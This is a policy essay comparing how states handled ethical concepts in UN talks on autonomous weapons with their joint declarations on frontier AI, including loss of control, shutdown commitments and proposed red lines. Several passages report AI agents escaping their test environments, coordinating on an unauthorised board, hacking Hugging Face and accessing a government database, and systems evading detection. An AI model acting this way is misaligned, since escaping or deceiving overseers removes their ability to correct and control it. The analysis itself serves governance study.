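| Kind of harm | Existing law | In the December 2025 draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian deaths and injuries in attacks | Detailed rules | Yes |
| Injuries worse than necessary | A long-standing ban | Yes |
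| Attacks on soldiers who surrender | A clear ban | No provision of its own |
| Severe damage to the natural environment | A ban in a 1977 treaty, recalled in the CCW's preamble | No |
| Police use against people | Human rights law | No |
| Bias in choosing targets | No specific rule in the law of war | Yes, under "should" |

The draft did not mention three kinds of harm that the law covers: harm from police use, harm to people who surrender, and harm to the environment. It did mention bias, although no specific rule covers it. The omission of police use is easy to explain, since the CCW is the wrong forum for it. The other two omissions are harder to explain, although some negotiators probably thought that the general duty to obey the law was enough.

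Delegations often tested disputed terms against existing law. The United States told the group on 2 September that it could work with some of these terms if the text explained how they related to distinction, proportionality and precaution. Two days before the final night, Canada, a close supporter of the chair's text, publicly applied much the same test to the phrase "ethical considerations". It pointed out that the law of war contains no obligation to consider ethics, called the phrase undefined, and preferred to delete it, though it was willing to move it to a paragraph on guidance for personnel.

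Bias could pass such a test because a biased weapon may kill civilians by mistake. The requirement was also easy for governments to accept, since they had only to reduce bias "as much as possible". Predictability was just as relevant to the law, as Pakistan and Brazil explained that morning, but requiring it might have ruled out weapons that some states wanted, and those states removed it.

Restating existing law can count against a provision. Austria defended paragraph 32, the ban on using weapons with unforeseeable effects, as existing law, and the United States found it redundant for the same reason. Israel would have kept the paragraph but removed the word "anticipated" to stay close to the wording of Additional Protocol I. Switzerland defended the neighbouring paragraphs on superfluous injury and attacks on civilians because they followed the wording of existing treaties. Those two paragraphs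 presumably remain in the adopted report, while paragraph 32 was reportedly among the final deletions.

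## What states have agreed about frontier AI

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 was the first of several joint texts on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In it, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the capabilities of these models are hard to predict, three years before the expert group reportedly deleted its ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects. The declaration also raised concerns that the models might cause catastrophic harm and that people might lose control of them. Later texts either developed or dropped these concerns.

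### Losing control of a model

After Bletchley, governments commissioned an International AI Safety Report from a large group of scientists. The 2025 edition defined loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". By this definition, a company has fully lost control of a system if copies are running on computers it cannot find or reach, whereas losing control for an afternoon before shutting the system down is only an incident.

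Governments have some experience of incidents involving AI agents. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes how agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. OpenAI presumably regained control of its agents both times.

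A commander can lose control of a weapon too, but this differs from losing control of an AI model. A search drone with no radio link is beyond its commander's reach from launch, but it runs out of fuel within hours. Until then it does what its designers built it to do, even if it does so in the wrong place. A model isn't limited by fuel, and anyone with access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can copy it. It may also work against the people overseeing it, whereas a weapon that mistakes a farmer's spade for a rifle doesn't try to hide the mistake. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that some systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

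Control also lies with a different party. An officer who controls a weapon answers to a chain of command and must obey the law of war, whereas a frontier model is controlled by a company whose duties depend on the country it operates in. The officer's control matters when the army uses the weapon, but a company can lose control of a model during training or testing, before selling it. The limits on time, area and targets that help with a drone have no obvious counterpart for a model that people use for tasks as different as homework and hacking. Developers rely instead on tests before release, monitoring, and the ability to switch the system off.

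An agreement could therefore solve one problem without solving the other. UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed them separately when he spoke to the Security Council on 24 November 2026, asking for common baselines and safeguards for frontier AI, and for humans to retain control over life-and-death decisions in war (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

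### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government kept the guest list for the first summit short. The United States, China and India all signed its declaration, and no participant publicly refused to sign. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* quotes the best-known phrase, that frontier AI has "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration also referred to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the task of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

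The phrase "issue of control" is cautious, since it could describe a chatbot that ignores an instruction. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the declaration stopped short of mentioning an AI takeover. The references to catastrophic harm and control both appear in the passage that explains why governments should act. The commitments that follow are to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies. Both concepts therefore rate "preamble only" on the survival scale.

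The EU's AI Act of 2024 repeats the control phrase almost word for word in its preamble. The Act also requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code from 2025, which helps companies comply, lists loss of control as one of these risks. So in the EU, a concept from a summit's stated reasons now affects how a binding law is applied.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU replaced "catastrophic" risks with "severe" ones in their statement. They were much more specific about control than at Bletchley, listing a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, including through deception or by copying itself without permission. They also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk in time for the next summit. Control thus became something states agreed to act on, though only voluntarily.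 The United States and India signed, but China, which took part, did not and apparently gave no public reason. Meanwhile, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to set their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

States never agreed on the shared thresholds. France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and proposed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The statement praised the two earlier summits for their work on safety but did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. It said much more about digital divides, inequality and access for developing countries. About 60 countries and organisations signed, including China and India.

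The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security. Some critics suspected that Britain was following Washington, which the government denied. If the government's stated reasons were the real ones, Britain refused because the text was too weak, which is rare. In the weapons talks, Austria and Brazil complained about every deletion but still joined the consensus.

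The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 regained the support of both states that had refused to endorse an earlier one. It was backed by 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations, but contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the number of endorsements at 91. The host drafted the text before counting the endorsements. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft for European delegations, has the same opening as the final version but leaves the number of countries blank.

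*AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) describes a declaration with seven themes, including access to AI resources, economic growth, science and social empowerment. The declaration places safety under secure and trusted systems, which it valued as a foundation for trust and economic benefits. A government could accept that reasoning without believing that AI poses any extreme danger.

| Summit | Signatories | Catastrophic harm | Loss of human control | Dignity | Fairness |
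| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes, among the reasons | Yes, as "issues of control" | No | Yes, alongside bias |
| Seoul (ministers), 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Replaced by "severe" risks | Yes, in detail | No | Yes, as a fair share of the benefits |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60, without the US and UK | No | No | No | Yes, as access and less inequality |
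| New Delhi, 2026 | 88, later 91 | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not | Yes, as shared benefits |

Fairness is the only one of the four concepts that lasted through the whole series, but its meaning shifted from fair treatment by algorithms to fair shares for countries. States can promise fair shares without requiring any developer to change a model.

None of the summit declarations seems to mention dignity, even though none deals with military use. Unlike UNESCO and the Council of Europe, the summits had no agreed language on dignity of their own, so whether a text mentions dignity seems to depend at least as much on the forum as on the subject.

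The number of signatories roughly tripled while catastrophic harm and control disappeared from the agreements. States may have given up these concepts in exchange for signatures, but the hosts also had different aims, since Britain called a summit about extreme risks and India called one about development. The change of subject suited many participants. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that they hoped to help middle powers shape AI and to keep its benefits from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies.

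### The UN resolutions and the scientific panel

At the General Assembly, the United States at first took the lead. It drafted resolution 78/265 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which more than 120 states co-sponsored and the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. The resolution covers only non-military AI. It promotes human oversight, for example through the review of automated decisions, so that a person refused a loan by an algorithm could ask a human to reconsider. This kind of oversight differs greatly from keeping control of a model that tries to escape. The resolution went further than any summit in one respect, by calling on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law.

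The Global Digital Compact of September 2024, which states adopted without a vote as part of a larger package on the future of the UN, came slightly closer to the concerns raised at Bletchley. It recognised the need to ensure human oversight of technology and the new risks that emerging technologies create for humanity, "some of which are not yet fully known". States promised to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* explains. The panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. It assesses the evidence but may not prescribe policy, and military AI is outside its scope.

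The United States had changed sides by the time the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Russia and China voted in favour, as did most American allies. No ethical concept was at stake in the vote. The United States objected to the UN as the forum, so rewording a text would not have answered its objection.

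### The Geneva dialogue of July 2026

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries. (EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, has over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries.)

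States worded the mandate of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance around development. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* gives its purpose as helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and "closing the digital divides between and within countries". The discussion largely followed the mandate. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), many countries depend on technology that they neither develop nor fully control, and have to choose between proprietary American systems and Chinese models with open weights. In this debate, "control" meant a country's control over the technology it uses, including whether a supplier could switch off a model it relies on. Whether anyone would be able to switch off a model is a separate problem.

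Safety was on the programme, and Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, wrote about it in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026). But CADE lists the summary's recurring themes as AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and children, and international cooperation, and does not include loss of control.

The only outcome document was the co-chairs' summary. Like the chair's summaries in the weapons talks, it commits no state to anything, so a concept that appears only there has not survived. The summary recorded calls for investment in computing power, data and skills. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

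### What changed in autumn 2026

The Hugging Face hack took place in the same month as the Geneva dialogue, and by September loss of control was a subject for heads of government. Leaders raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate, as the Center on International Cooperation reports, compared with five delegations four years earlier. (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News article, has 135.)

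On 21 September, Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It had 22 signatories at launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Its central statement is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Unlike the weapons group, the signatories did not qualify "control" with "context-appropriate". They asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents, and asked UN members to explore a new international institution. That body would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

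Türkiye's foreign minister signed the call 17 days after the Turkish delegation in Geneva stated for the record that the weapons report did not require constant direct human control. The two positions are compatible, but Türkiye evidently found it easier to accept unqualified human control as a demand on foreign AI companies than on its own drones. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council was among the first signatories.

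President Trump rejected AI oversight as a "globalist scheme" in a speech to the General Assembly (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) quotes his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". The day after the speech, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". American companies took a different line at the meeting. According to Xinhua, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted advanced AI kept under "meaningful human control", a phrase the weapons group had left out of its formula. He and Bengio asked for a common system for reporting incidents.

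China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, President Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump again opposed global rules. But China did not sign the September call, so it has not yet backed its support for human control with a commitment to outside evaluation.

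The United States and China did reach a narrow agreement with each other in late September, setting up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. They also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it remained unclear which incidents would be serious enough to communicate and what each side would have to tell the other. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and got into a Chinese bank, officials could use the channel but would not be obliged to.

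On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is weaker than human control, because someone who only passes on a machine's recommendation is also involved, and a single drone strike would probably not count as a major operation. Bessent spoke on the last full day of the Review Conference in Geneva, where the United States was arguing against a treaty on the same subject.

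### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed in Paris on 9 November, is the most detailed text since Seoul. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google or any Chinese developer. The United Kingdom, which had found the 2025 Paris statement inadequate on security, accepted this one.

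In the first of the declaration's three commitments, the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including those from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Loss of control is therefore part of a commitment to act, though a voluntary one, and is treated in more practical detail than in any earlier text on general AI. The declaration again omits dignity, and the word "catastrophic" has not returned. The nearest phrases are "serious harm" and "large-scale damages".

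The Paris declaration cites the September call with approval but softens some of its demands. It drops the demand for "mandatory" testing before release. Developers now support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. Another sentence sounds stricter, promising strict compliance with safety standards and independent third-party evaluation, but the standards are those that national authorities set or recognise, so the promise has no content in a country that has none.

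Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. The reference to internal use is valuable because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. But a developer no longer controls a copy that has reached someone else's computers, or a model whose weights anyone can download. The commitment therefore covers incidents that a company can still end by itself, but not a complete loss of control. This limit is reasonable, since nobody can honestly promise to switch off a system they cannot reach. Preventing that situation depends on earlier testing and security, and the declaration is less definite about those.

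Two weeks later, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The summit's Call to Action, as described in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), called for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South, where participants also wanted regional pools of computing power. Access to AI was therefore a large part of the outcome, even though the meeting was about safety. Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

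### Red lines

Experts have asked for firmer limits. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the General Assembly's September 2025 session, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. It cited treaties on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents and asked for enforcement as well as prohibition. Its organisers suggested examples of red lines but left the choice to governments. In *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*, Semafor doubted from the start that the United States and China would slow down to enact such limits.

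By early December 2026 states had not agreed on international red lines for AI. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for them in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*), but he speaks for his office, not for any state. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, wants governments to go further. Its *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) called for licences before companies develop a system and for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

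| Proposed limit | Who has proposed it | How far states have gone together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | Organisers of the 2025 call; Guterres | The US and China agreed in 2024; the US, Britain and France promised it in 2022 |
| No system that people cannot shut down | Organisers of the 2025 call | Nine governments signed a text in which companies promise shutdown mechanisms |
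| No model may copy itself without permission | Organisers of the 2025 call | 27 countries and the EU named it as a possible severe risk in Seoul |
| No use of AI to develop biological weapons | Organisers of the 2025 call; Anthropic's Dario Amodei | A 1972 treaty bans the weapons; no joint text separately bans AI assistance |
| Mandatory tests before release | 20 countries and the European Commission | An appeal to companies; binding only in the EU, for the most capable models |
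| Licences before development | Future of Life Institute | Nothing in the joint texts |
| A halt to recursive self-improvement | Future of Life Institute | Nothing in the joint texts |

States have gone furthest on nuclear weapons, where the limit requires them to give up little. For frontier models, they have mostly taken up proposals that produce information, such as evaluations and incident reports. They have not jointly barred any company from building a model.

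The closest thing to a rule against dangerous models is still the promise companies made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below a threshold. Each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model crosses it. A developer that decides a dangerous model is safe enough violates no obligation to any government, unless its own country's law imposes one.

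## Whether the pattern allows a global consensus on frontier AI

A firmer rule on frontier models would need support from governments that agreed on very little about weapons. How much we can infer about the rule's chances from the weapons talks depends on why some concepts survived those talks and others did not.

### Four explanations

Campaigners usually blame the great powers, saying they delete whatever would bind their forces. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said that the American team in Geneva included Pentagon representatives and lawyers "prepared to defend U.S. military autonomy", according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which summarises the Washington Post's account. The deleted cap on the number of attacks fits this explanation, because it would have limited what a drone could do after launch. The deleted phrase "due regard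 for ethical considerations" fits badly, because it came under "should" and had no test attached, so it would have required hardly any commander to change an order. Canada, which is not a great power and supported the chair's draft, also wanted to delete the phrase.

Canada's reason was that the law of war contains no duty to consider ethics. This suggests that concepts survive if earlier law defines them. Responsibility fits this explanation, because states have accepted since 1907 that they answer for the acts of their armed forces. Human rights law fits it less well. Courts have spent decades working out when human rights law allows the state to kill, and in December 2025 the UN General Assembly affirmed in resolution 80/57 that it applies to autonomous weapons. Nine months later, the expert group narrowed its own reference from international law in general to the law of war, as Human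 Rights Watch reported.

Vague words may survive because each state can read them in its own way. "Control and human judgement" survived, and Austria and Russia soon interpreted it differently. States can also read the mandate of November 2026 in different ways. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, who considers the legal status and content of the future instrument deliberately ambiguous. But Canada objected to "ethical considerations" partly because it was among the vaguest phrases in the draft, so a government may accept a vague word only if it expects to interpret the word itself.

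Whether anyone can check a state's compliance with a duty also seems to affect whether the duty survives, but it is unclear whether being checkable helps or hurts. States might resist checkable duties because they could be caught breaking them. The loss of traceability fits this explanation, since it would have left a record of what a weapon did, but the limits on time and area are easy to check and apparently survived. Or states might prefer checkable duties because a lawyer can tell a commander exactly what they require. That fits the limits on time and area but not the loss of the cap on attacks, which Human Rights Watch (2026) had listed beside them as a key element to keep. Perhaps who does the checking matters more. A state carries out its own legal reviews, and that duty became firmer, whereas a court or a parliament could demand the records that traceability produces.

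Most of these facts fit the rule that a concept got through if no state willing to use its veto expected it to require anything new, either now or in a later treaty. A concept could meet that condition by restating settled law or by being vague. The rule covers the ethics phrase only because it includes later treaties. That also makes the rule suspiciously hard to refute, since one can nearly always imagine a later treaty that would require something new. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from one document, and delegates made the last changes to it behind closed doors.

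### The pessimistic argument

A pessimist about frontier AI can argue as follows:

1. Global safety norms need moral concepts that governments share.
2. In the weapons talks, only concepts that were already law, or were vague, survived.
3. Frontier AI involves the same powers and similar stakes.
4. A demanding global consensus on frontier AI is therefore unlikely.

A norm is demanding here if it makes some developer or government do something it would not otherwise have done. The argument also depends on the unstated premise that neither settled law nor vague wording can support such a norm. This is true of vague wording almost by definition, and it is true of law at present because very little international law covers frontier models, which leaves little to restate.

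### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

People often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Two people can support the same law protecting an endangered species, one because she believes God created it and the other because it might yield a medicine. Sunstein thought that judges who disagree about fundamental principles should often decide cases on narrow grounds, without settling that disagreement.

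The CCW has produced at least one such agreement. In 1995 its parties agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people. A government could support the ban because it found the weapon cruel, did not want to care for thousands of blinded veterans, or feared that cheap lasers would spread to its enemies. The United States, Russia and China have all joined, and none had to accept a theory of dignity first. This evidence is old, though. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) dates the most recent CCW protocol to 2003.

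Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. Constitutions contain many such principles, and "control and human judgement" is another. Austria and Russia both accepted the words, but they would probably disagree about whether a drone that searches for six hours without a radio link meets that standard. So the weapons talks produced agreement on abstractions, which is less useful for safety than agreement on particular cases. Negotiators on frontier AI could start with conduct instead, such as whether developers must test their shutdown mechanisms, and leave out the reasons.

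The first premise is therefore too strong. But states that agree on conduct for different reasons can still disagree when a new case makes them return to those reasons. If they agree that developers must stop a dangerous model, they still have to decide what counts as dangerous. China might call a model dangerous for helping dissidents organise, on the ground that this threatens social order, while European governments might think the same model respects its users' autonomy.

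The philosopher John Rawls was more concerned with how long agreements last. In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions or philosophies accept the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. His example was religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe, when Catholics and Protestants would each have suppressed the other faith if they had become strong enough.

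Rawls was writing about the citizens of a democracy, and agreement is harder between governments that barely trust each other. A deal on AI between the United States and China would almost certainly begin as a truce, and American policy can change quickly. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) lists the 3 states that opposed the December 2024 resolution and the 15 that abstained, and the United States is in neither group. In October 2026 the United States voted against that year's resolution. The later text asked for more, but the country had also changed its government. Rawls thought a truce could gradually become a matter of principle, as toleration did, but that change took generations.

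### Moral disagreement or the veto

The second premise is roughly accurate. The clearest exceptions are the limits on time, area and types of targets, which are fairly precise, but even these were worded with "should" and mostly repeated what the group had agreed in 2023. It is less clear what the premise proves. Most of the delegations that spoke could accept the draft of 3 September 2026, which still contained predictability and, presumably, the ethics phrase. The later deletions show what a few governments would not allow, which is weak evidence that the rest of the world lacks shared concepts.

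The General Assembly provides a partial test because it can vote. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports that the Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons mentioned concerns from "ethical perspectives". Its 2025 resolution named human rights law. The expert group's text ended up with neither, so removing the veto seems to help keep such language. But both phrases are in the preambles, which give the reasons for the resolutions. The majority could have put ethics into an operative provision but did not, perhaps because it wanted the largest possible vote.

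### Whether frontier AI resembles a weapon

The powers are only partly the same. Russia did the most to block the word "negotiate" in November, but it has no leading frontier developer, so an agreement could be useful without it. In a UN forum that works by consensus, however, Russia would still have a veto and could use it over an unrelated issue. At the Review Conference, Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's speaking rights, according to Rauf. The conference never formally adopted its agenda and did all of the week's work informally.

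Autonomous weapons and frontier AI differ more in whom they are likely to harm. The people an autonomous weapon hits by mistake are usually in another country. A model that escapes its developer's control may do its first damage at home, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another company based in the United States. This gives governments a selfish reason to want developers to be careful, and invented figures can illustrate how strong that reason is.

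Suppose extra safety work on a model would cost a country $2 billion and lose it another $10 billion by letting a foreign rival get ahead. The work would cut the chance of a disaster that would cost the country $500 billion by one percentage point, for an expected saving of $5 billion. If the country acts alone, it loses $12 billion to save $5 billion. If the rival does the same work, neither falls behind, and each pays $2 billion to save $5 billion. A country gains by acting alone only if *pD* > *c* + *L*, where *p* is the reduction in risk, *D* the damage at home, *c* the cost of the work and *L* the loss from falling behind. It gains from a joint agreement if *pD* > *c*, and gains more if the rival's safety work also protects it.

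For a weapon whose errors would cost its owner only $20 billion, the expected saving falls to $0.2 billion, so even joint restraint is not worth the cost unless the owner expects such weapons to be used against it. A power that mostly fights weaker enemies gains little from their restraint. The risk of losing control therefore changes the incentives only for a government that believes in it. A government that thinks the safety work reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1 would expect to save $0.5 billion and would also refuse the joint deal. Each government would also have to know that its rival was doing the safety work. In the weapons talks, Türkiye refused in advance to share source code or training data, and nothing suggests that the United States or China would be more open about their best models.

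An accident can change these beliefs quickly. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and on 26 September states adopted a convention that requires them to notify others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The Soviet Union, which had kept quiet about the explosion for two days, signed it. But the convention only requires states to share information, and it lets them choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. States did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on them to review each other's reports. In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face hack, the United States and China agreed to communicate about AI incidents, which looks like the beginning of a similar sequence.

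The comparison with a civilian reactor is also limited, because armies use the same general-purpose models. NV cites the Post's report that American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A duty to test a model before release, or to stop it after an incident, could therefore affect a military operation. States would probably exempt military use, as they did in the Council of Europe's convention, which would leave out some of the highest-stakes uses.

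Negotiators on frontier AI also have much less law to draw on. Nobody can easily claim that existing law already covers a model that copies itself, so one of the most effective arguments in Geneva is unavailable. Negotiators also lose their safest source of wording. Delegations rejected "traceability" as unclear even after a university representative had defined it, and many terms in frontier safety are newer and less settled.

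The lack of legal definitions probably makes agreement harder where every state has a veto, because a reluctant government can easily object to an undefined term. It matters less where willing governments write the text. The ministers in Seoul named deception and self-copying as risks without a legal definition of either, although states never produced the shared thresholds they had promised there.

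The pessimistic conclusion is thus more plausible than the argument for it. It seems unlikely that every government will accept a demanding text in the next few years, mainly because of the veto and the difficulty of checking on rivals. Different moral concepts add to the problem, but governments have worked around those before.

### Votes in the General Assembly

On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to ask the CCW to start negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. Løvold lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The resolutions had asked for more almost every year, and support had hardly changed since 2024. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives the committee's 2025 tally, and the United Nations library record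 gives that year's final vote.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report on states' views |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York, open to all states |
| Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | The same |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | That the CCW complete its elements, with a view to negotiations |
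| Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | The same |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW advance to negotiations |

These votes are an imperfect guide to moral views. Fiji abstained in December 2024, although its reply to the UN that year had appealed to dignity. Some of the 163 may also have voted for an "instrument" because the word leaves open whether it will be binding.

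The large majority had little effect on the CCW. Six days before the vote, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed a mandate to negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks a year. Three weeks after the vote, the Review Conference dropped both "negotiate" and "protocol".

The General Assembly could adopt a resolution on frontier AI that includes concepts the leading developers' governments reject. It has already done this for nuclear weapons. In 2025 it demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over their command systems, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations summary. But the United States and Russia opposed that resolution, and it does not bind them. If the leading developers' governments also opposed a resolution on frontier AI, it would show what most states want but would not oblige any developer to change a model.

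A large majority is not certain either. On 25 November 2026 another committee approved a Russian draft on the governance of non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States accused the draft of favouring particular technologies, while Canada said its objections were mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next global dialogue on AI. In the United Kingdom's view, the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus. Much of the dispute was about who should run the discussion, and it split states that might have agreed on a safety rule.

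### Treaties among the willing

States that want a binding treaty can write one without the others. In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could agree only on tighter restrictions on landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention. By the end of 1997, 122 states had signed the ban. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. Huxiu's *美俄在联合国闭门删掉了AI武器的“人类刹车”，11月将迎关键一役* (2026) cites a Red Cross adviser who argued that such treaties establish a norm that even states outside them hesitate to break.

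For landmines, this was truer 15 years ago than it is now. Russia has laid them on a huge scale in Ukraine, the United States supplied some to Ukraine in 2024, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty. A norm that influences even non-members when they feel safe can lose members when they feel threatened.

Campaigners see two ways to do the same for autonomous weapons. Rauf expects the choice to depend on what the CCW achieves in 2027 and 2028. One is a process outside the CCW, like the one that began in Oslo in 2007 and led to the ban on cluster munitions. The other uses Article 8 of the CCW, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains. If any party proposes a new protocol in writing and at least 65 of the 128 parties agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. In September, the coalition counted 70 parties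 in favour of negotiations, which would be enough. But Article 8 also requires any protocol to be adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", and the 1980 conference adopted the Convention by consensus. A reluctant state could therefore argue that it can still veto the protocol when the conference comes to adopt it.

The landmine treaty is a poor model for frontier AI. Every country that joins it has to stop laying mines, so each new member does some good. Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so their promise not to train a dangerous model would change almost nothing. If the United States and China stayed out of an AI treaty, its members could write a binding text with whatever concepts they liked, but they could influence the leading developers only indirectly.

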